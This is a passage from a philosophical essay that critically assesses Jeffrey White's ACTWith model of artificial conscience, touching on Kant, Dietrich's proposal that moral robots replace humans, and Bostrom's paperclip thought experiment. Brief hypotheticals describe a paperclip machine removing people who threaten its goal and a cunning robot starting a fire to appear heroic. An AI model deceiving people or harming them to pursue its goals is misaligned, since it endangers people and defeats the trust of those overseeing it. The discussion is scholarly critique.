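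White treats agreement with Kant as evidence for his model, though he could keep the model without Kant. But he has rewritten Kant's principle in terms of disgust and reverence, and he explains reverence through mirroring. Disgust and mirroring are also the two mechanisms from which he built the model's closed and open settings. If a machine designed around those mechanisms produced the rewritten rules, that would be weak evidence that it had found Kant's.

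### Duty that costs more than it returns

Comfort seems a poor measure of goodness when doing right involves hardship, and White recognizes that it often does. In the preface to the book manuscript, he says that people, unlike rocks, can use their energy "to move away from rest and into turbulence". In the introduction, he describes a just society as one where everyone is free to look for chances to sacrifice their own interests to do right. *Augmenting morality through ethics education* presents whistleblowers as moral exemplars, though they risk reprisals.

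The example of the soldier on the hill suggests one reply, that an act that requires a sacrifice now may benefit the agent later. This does not help with a whistleblower whose career never recovers. White's better reply is that the agent must also live with the person it becomes. If the whistleblower kept quiet, he might be comfortable in every way except that he despised himself, and the strain of this could be worse than losing his job.

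This is believable as psychology, but it changes White's original measure, which was effort that could be counted in calories. Self-contempt can't be measured that way. If any strong reluctance counts as effort, whatever a person chooses will turn out to have been the low-energy option, and the theory no longer predicts anything. To avoid this, White would need a way to measure the strain before the person chooses.

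### What agents seek and what they ought to seek

Even if all agents sought low-energy situations, it would not follow that they ought to. White makes much the same point in *Models of Moral Cognition*, against psychologists who base morality on evolved intuition. There he adapts Mill's "famously mistaken" line into the claim that we know what is worth seeking only because people seek it.

Hastings Rashdall, an early twentieth-century English philosopher, thought that moral distinctions might be objective truths like those of mathematics, and warned against basing them on emotions that had merely helped the species survive. He also argued that nobody can rank one motive above another without considering the circumstances. White concludes from this that when moral feelings conflict, people need an objective way to compare the results of acting on them. Peter Singer goes further, proposing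 to separate moral judgments that have a rational basis from those people owe to their evolutionary and cultural history, and discard the rest.

White agrees that evolved feelings may describe what people do without telling them what they should do. In his account, people use reason to construct ideals, which allow them to endure a bad feeling now for the sake of something better. But the same argument applies to his energy measure, because our preference for ease also evolved. Yet later in the paper White says that energetic terms provide "a universal basis for the moral judgment over any given situation".

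Energy could still have a more modest use. If someone already accepts that other people's hardship matters, the effort a person needs to get through the day is a reasonable first estimate of how badly off that person is. This estimate would help the passer-by decide who needs him most. The judgment that he ought to help would have to come from the ideal, which White does not derive from energy.

### What building the agent could settle

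In the general-theory chapter, White first writes that the moral law emerges from the model's normal operation, and that this demonstrates the model's adequacy. A few pages later, he calls this a weighty assertion and admits there is only one way to test it: "we must build it". The admission is more accurate, since he had not built an agent from which any law could emerge.

Building such an agent would show whether experience of this kind leads a machine to the rules, though not whether the rules are correct. The result would also depend on what the builders put in. If they gave the agent a coupling like Yoshida and Man's, the rule against putting others into bad situations might well appear, but largely because of the 0.5 built into the coupling. A fairer test would compare agents with and without the coupling, and include some that could reduce their discomfort just by looking away.

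## Building an artificial moral agent on the model, and how others responded

White wants to build a machine that is close to a person. It has a body, because he thinks an agent can put itself in someone else's situation only if the two share some physical experience. It can make mistakes and learn from them, and it produces its own principles or tests the ones it receives. Its makers start it off by setting a good example.

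White gives two reasons for modeling artificial moral agents on humans. First, the components of human morality, such as autonomy and compassion, are fairly well known, while nobody knows how to construct a non-human morality. Second, people have no standard other than the human one for calling a machine moral. But this second reason concerns how people would judge a machine's conduct, and a machine could meet a human standard without working internally as humans do, just as a pocket calculator meets the human standard for arithmetic.

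White adds that people already treat objects as if they had minds. They think of a word processor as believing that a word is misspelled, and some once kept rocks as pets. He expects a machine to fit into society more easily if it really has the capacities people ascribe to it.

### Replacing people with something better

The philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that humans do more harm than good. He proposes that they program robots with their best moral theories, so that the robots have only humanity's good side, and then let the robots replace them. White objects that this is premature because nobody has put those theories into a form that a computer could use, and designers cannot build moral superiority without being able to say what it is.

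White's objection is hard to reconcile with his own method. Parents sometimes raise children who are better people than they are, and they do it by example and correction, without defining moral superiority. White wants his machine to learn in much the same way. His objection therefore counts against programming a theory into the replacements, but not against replacing people with machines that had learned as he recommends.

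White also replies that the successors would have to resemble people in order to cooperate with them, so Dietrich is only asking for beings like us but better. Parents and teachers have always wanted that, and moral education may be a more efficient way to get it. White hopes that people who try to teach morality to machines will learn enough about themselves to become their own superior replacements. This is a reasonable motive for the research even if no one finishes the machine. But White's reply does not address the end of humanity, which is the part of Dietrich's plan that most people would mind, and which parents do not intend when they want their children to live better than they did.

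Laszlo Versenyi gives White a stronger reason to build moral robots. In 1974, Versenyi argued that people with the talent to make them have a duty to do so, because Kant held that rational beings necessarily want to develop all their powers. White agrees and concludes that it would be wrong not to build them. This argument is too broad, since people also have a talent for designing nerve gas, and Kant does not oblige them to use it. Whether people should use a talent depends on what they would do with it, and the dispute is over whether building moral robots is a good use of one.

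Versenyi also foresaw that designers would begin with "holy robots", which follow the moral law perfectly because they have no feelings to distract them. They resemble the divine will in Kant, to which "ought" does not apply because it always wills what the moral law requires. Versenyi thought a programmer could make such robots more human by loosening their programming, for example by letting them break the law at random or a fixed percentage of the time. Kant could not explain how reason moves people to act, so in Versenyi's view he could not say that people work differently from these modified robots.

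White answers that nobody else has explained this either, and that Kant at least proposed a candidate, conscience. White could have objected more simply that a robot that breaks a promise because of a random number has felt no temptation and learns nothing from the lapse. In White's model, an agent goes wrong because it left something out of its comparison, and it can include that the next time. This is an advantage over Versenyi's loosened robot, but any machine that learns from its errors has it too.

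### Paperclips and copies

In a footnote, White disputes Nick Bostrom's claims that future artificial agents need not think like humans, could pursue any goal, and would be easy to copy.

White answers the first point by saying that the ACTWith model is human-like because it draws on research into human minds. But this describes only his own design, while Bostrom is discussing what someone could build. White acknowledges at the end of the note that Bostrom is not writing about moral agency.

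White's answer about goals is that agents seek comfort, which leaves a designer free to build a machine that needs paperclips. But the drive for comfort might still change how the machine pursues its goal. White's agent rests when it has met its need, so a machine that needed a thousand paperclips might stop at a thousand, whereas Bostrom's machine would keep making more.

However, the soldier in White's example climbs a hill now to save effort later, and the machine could reason the same way. It might guard its thousand paperclips, store spares, and get rid of anyone who could take them. How far it went would depend on how far ahead it looked and how much risk it accepted, and the low-energy principle does not determine either. Seeking comfort can limit how much an agent wants, but it does not rule out arbitrary goals or make the agent care about people in its way.

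White holds that a moral agent needs its own place in the world, because its motives come from comparing that place with others. A copy of an agent would begin a separate life once switched on, but it would start with the original's memories, habits and principles, which are what a buyer of moral robots would be paying for. A manufacturer could train one conscience and install it in ten thousand machines, which would then share any blind spots it had.

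### Learning from exemplars

White thinks the agent needs moral exemplars because without them it would have too many possible actions to search through. The agent treats itself and the exemplar as two situations, feels the difference, and moves toward the exemplar. Its first exemplars will be the people around it, so White warns that if such an agent turns out badly, its makers' morals may be as much to blame as their engineering.

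The machine also has to choose whom to imitate. White writes that it will adopt ways of acting that might lead to lower-energy states. But he also says that selfish people often end up rich and comfortable, while a habitually open person takes on more and more of other people's troubles. A machine that imitated people with easy lives would copy Scrooge rather than the whistleblower. White could have the machine imitate those it reveres, but then it would need some of the moral sense it is supposed to be learning. In practice, its teachers would probably have to choose for it, as they do for children.

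*Augmenting morality through ethics education* cites work by Han and Dawson, who found that exemplars move people more when they seem relatable and attainable. A machine that feels no hunger and has no career to lose may find few people relatable. This gives White a practical reason to want a human-like body for the machine, although a body would not remove social differences such as the lack of a career.

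People can also come to imitate robots. White imagines a factory worker who despises robots but comes to aspire to their efficiency and indifference to others. He has a related fear about care robots, because a human nurse may fight an insurer's decision to stop treatment, while a robot that runs on the insurer's rules has no reason to. If people leave such decisions to machines for long enough, they may stop asking what a life is worth.

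### Moral status

If the machine succeeded, White thinks it would deserve a place in the moral community. He considers two kinds of grounds for this. The first is internal to the machine, which makes its own principles and tries to become the best self it can be. The second is how people relate to it. David Levy, for example, argues that people will grow fond of conscious robots and therefore treat them as having rights, and he fears that people who mistreat robots will go on to mistreat one another. White takes this seriously but does not think relationships are enough, because people personify things too easily.

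Good behaviour is also not enough to show that a robot is a moral agent. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White imagines a cleaning robot that stops work to save a neighbour's cat from a burning house. It looks like a moral agent, but a cunning robot might have started the fire to look like a hero. Such a robot could also justify its decisions persuasively, so the same doubt applies to Moor's test.

The alternative is to look inside the machine for a working conscience. But White allows that an agent can either represent the difference between two situations in symbols or feel it, so a program could store the difference as a number and go through all four modes without feeling anything. Many people would say that their moral obligations to the machine depend on whether it feels, and White does not explain how a machine that calculates the difference could come to feel it.

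White insists that people must not build a machine that qualifies as a moral agent to be a weapon, a slave or a source of pleasure, and he asks what they would think if robots bred human beings to be docile. Yet he also approvingly quotes Versenyi's view that people should treat robots in whatever way benefits people most. On that principle, a robot would lose its protection whenever exploiting it benefited people most. White's own rule, that one should not put others in situations one would not seek oneself, protects the robot better.

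### What an engineer would have to add

White offers the model as a minimum architecture. Besides a rule for when to open, an engineer would have to supply at least four things:

- A way to represent situations. White pictures the comparison as laying surfaces over one another, each standing for a range of possible actions, and admits that his account is simplified. The engineer would have to decide which features of the icy street go into the comparison, and how the machine should guess at those it cannot observe.
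- A measure of energy that works for different bodies. A robot's battery charge and a sick man's blood sugar are both stores of energy, but losing a tenth of one is not equivalent to losing a tenth of the other. White notes that the baseline varies between agents, and within one agent between work and sleep. He also says that a realistic version would need separate measures for the agent and the world.
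- A learning procedure. White mentions that repeated cycles refine understanding by producing error signals and feeding them back. *Augmenting morality through ethics education* adds that c/o reduces the difference between the felt situation and a better one, and that the adjustment becomes a policy, such as an ethical principle. The engineer would still need to know how much to adjust after each error, and which of the agent's many assumptions to change.
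- A rule for ending the cycle. The same paper compares the model with the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), a description of how combat pilots make decisions. It discusses work by Marra and McNeil, who describe a robot stuck in such a loop. A more assertive robot could free itself by trying something with a low chance of success. White wants his agent to linger over another person's situation, so it may be especially likely to get stuck. But if its designers made it assertive enough to escape, it might act before it understood the sick man.

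These choices would largely determine how the machine behaved. Two teams could follow White's description faithfully and build machines that treated the sick man in opposite ways, so one machine's failure would not refute the model.

### Implementation and reception

No one appears to have built an ACTWith agent. *Augmenting morality through ethics education* still treats how to program true machine autonomy as a question for students to discuss. The closest thing to an implementation was a course at the University of Twente in spring 2020, in which small groups of students each took one step of the cycle. Some groups looked for dangers, some considered other people's perspectives, and others worked on plans for action. The groups had to pass their findings to one another.

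White has used the model mostly for teaching, by his count in more than thirty courses with thousands of students. He describes their feedback as positive but acknowledges that no one has studied whether the model works as a teaching tool.

Other scholars have taken little notice of the ACTWith model. An online index of philosophy lists six citations of the 2010 chapter and one of the general-theory chapter, which may include White's own later papers. The book manuscript has attracted more readers. According to White's CV, it ranked 327th in total downloads among more than 87,000 documents on the website PhilPapers. Downloads show interest, but not whether readers used or assessed the argument.

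White also finds his four steps in other people's programmes, including workshops on "moral imagination" at Google that Lange and colleagues describe. He presents these programmes as parallel efforts, so they are not evidence that Google adopted his model.

The clearest published criticism of White is a reply to his later work *Autonomous Reboot*. The critic argues that White is strongly committed to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. The critic proposes that a machine is autonomous when members of the moral community respond to its actions with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. The charge of functionalism partly applies to the ACTWith model too, since White describes it as independent of any particular hardware, although he also insists that it needs a body. The critic's proposal has trouble with the burning house example,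 because the neighbours might be grateful to the robot that started the fire.

### White's later work

White first extended the approach to psychopathy, in *An information processing model of psychopathy and anti-social personality disorders*. By 2025 he had changed his account of psychopathy. *Augmenting morality through ethics education* describes the c/c style as merely active. It treats psychopathy as a cycle in which the opening steps get too little weight, so the person never becomes invested in what happens to others. This fits a manipulative psychopath better than the earlier account did, because someone can understand other people well without caring about them.

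*Autonomous Reboot*, which became two journal articles in 2022, answers a 2009 challenge from Ryan Tonkens, who asked machine ethicists to describe a machine that was rational and free in Kant's sense and also perfectly ethical. He thought success would be as bad as failure, because people would be making the machine for their own purposes and so treating it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. Once the machine understood Kant, it would have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent.

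White replies that the makers do nothing wrong if they act in good conscience and leave the machine free to pursue its own moral ends. This is a good answer, because Kant objects only to treating someone merely as a means. Parents who hope their child will one day help on the farm do not wrong the child if they also love the child for its own sake. But White's condition would rule out many of the purposes people build robots for, including the military ones he condemns.

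White concedes that his argument does not provide the perfect reliability that Tonkens says machine ethicists want. He questions that goal, since a free agent must be able to do wrong. He therefore answers the part of Tonkens's challenge that concerns Kant but rejects the demand for reliability, which would matter most to anyone living with the machine.

The paper keeps its focus on conscience and now bases the low-energy idea on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces itself. A cell, for example, makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. White combines this with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that feelings reflect how easy or strained life is. Strain is a better measure than calories because it can include self-contempt. But White then compares agents to molecules, which also tend toward their least strained arrangement, so this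 tendency cannot be what makes an agent moral.

For that, White turns to Kant's "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members make the laws they all obey. He argues that agents shape the surroundings they depend on, so an autonomous agent must aim for a world that supports autonomy in general. An agent does need surroundings that support its own freedom, but some tyrants have kept their freedom for decades by taking away everyone else's. Self-maintenance therefore does not by itself lead to Kant's ideal.

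White's CV lists him as a visiting researcher in cognitive neurorobotics at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology from 2017. With Jun Tani, a professor there, he wrote a three-part article on the structure essential to consciousness (2016–2017) and *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world* (2022). Neither conscience nor the ACTWith model appears in these titles, but in 2017 White gave a seminar in Okinawa on the prospects for fully autonomous moral agents. In 2025 he wrote that an AI might one day excel at understanding others without judging them, and that until then people would have to rely on themselves and on human exemplars.
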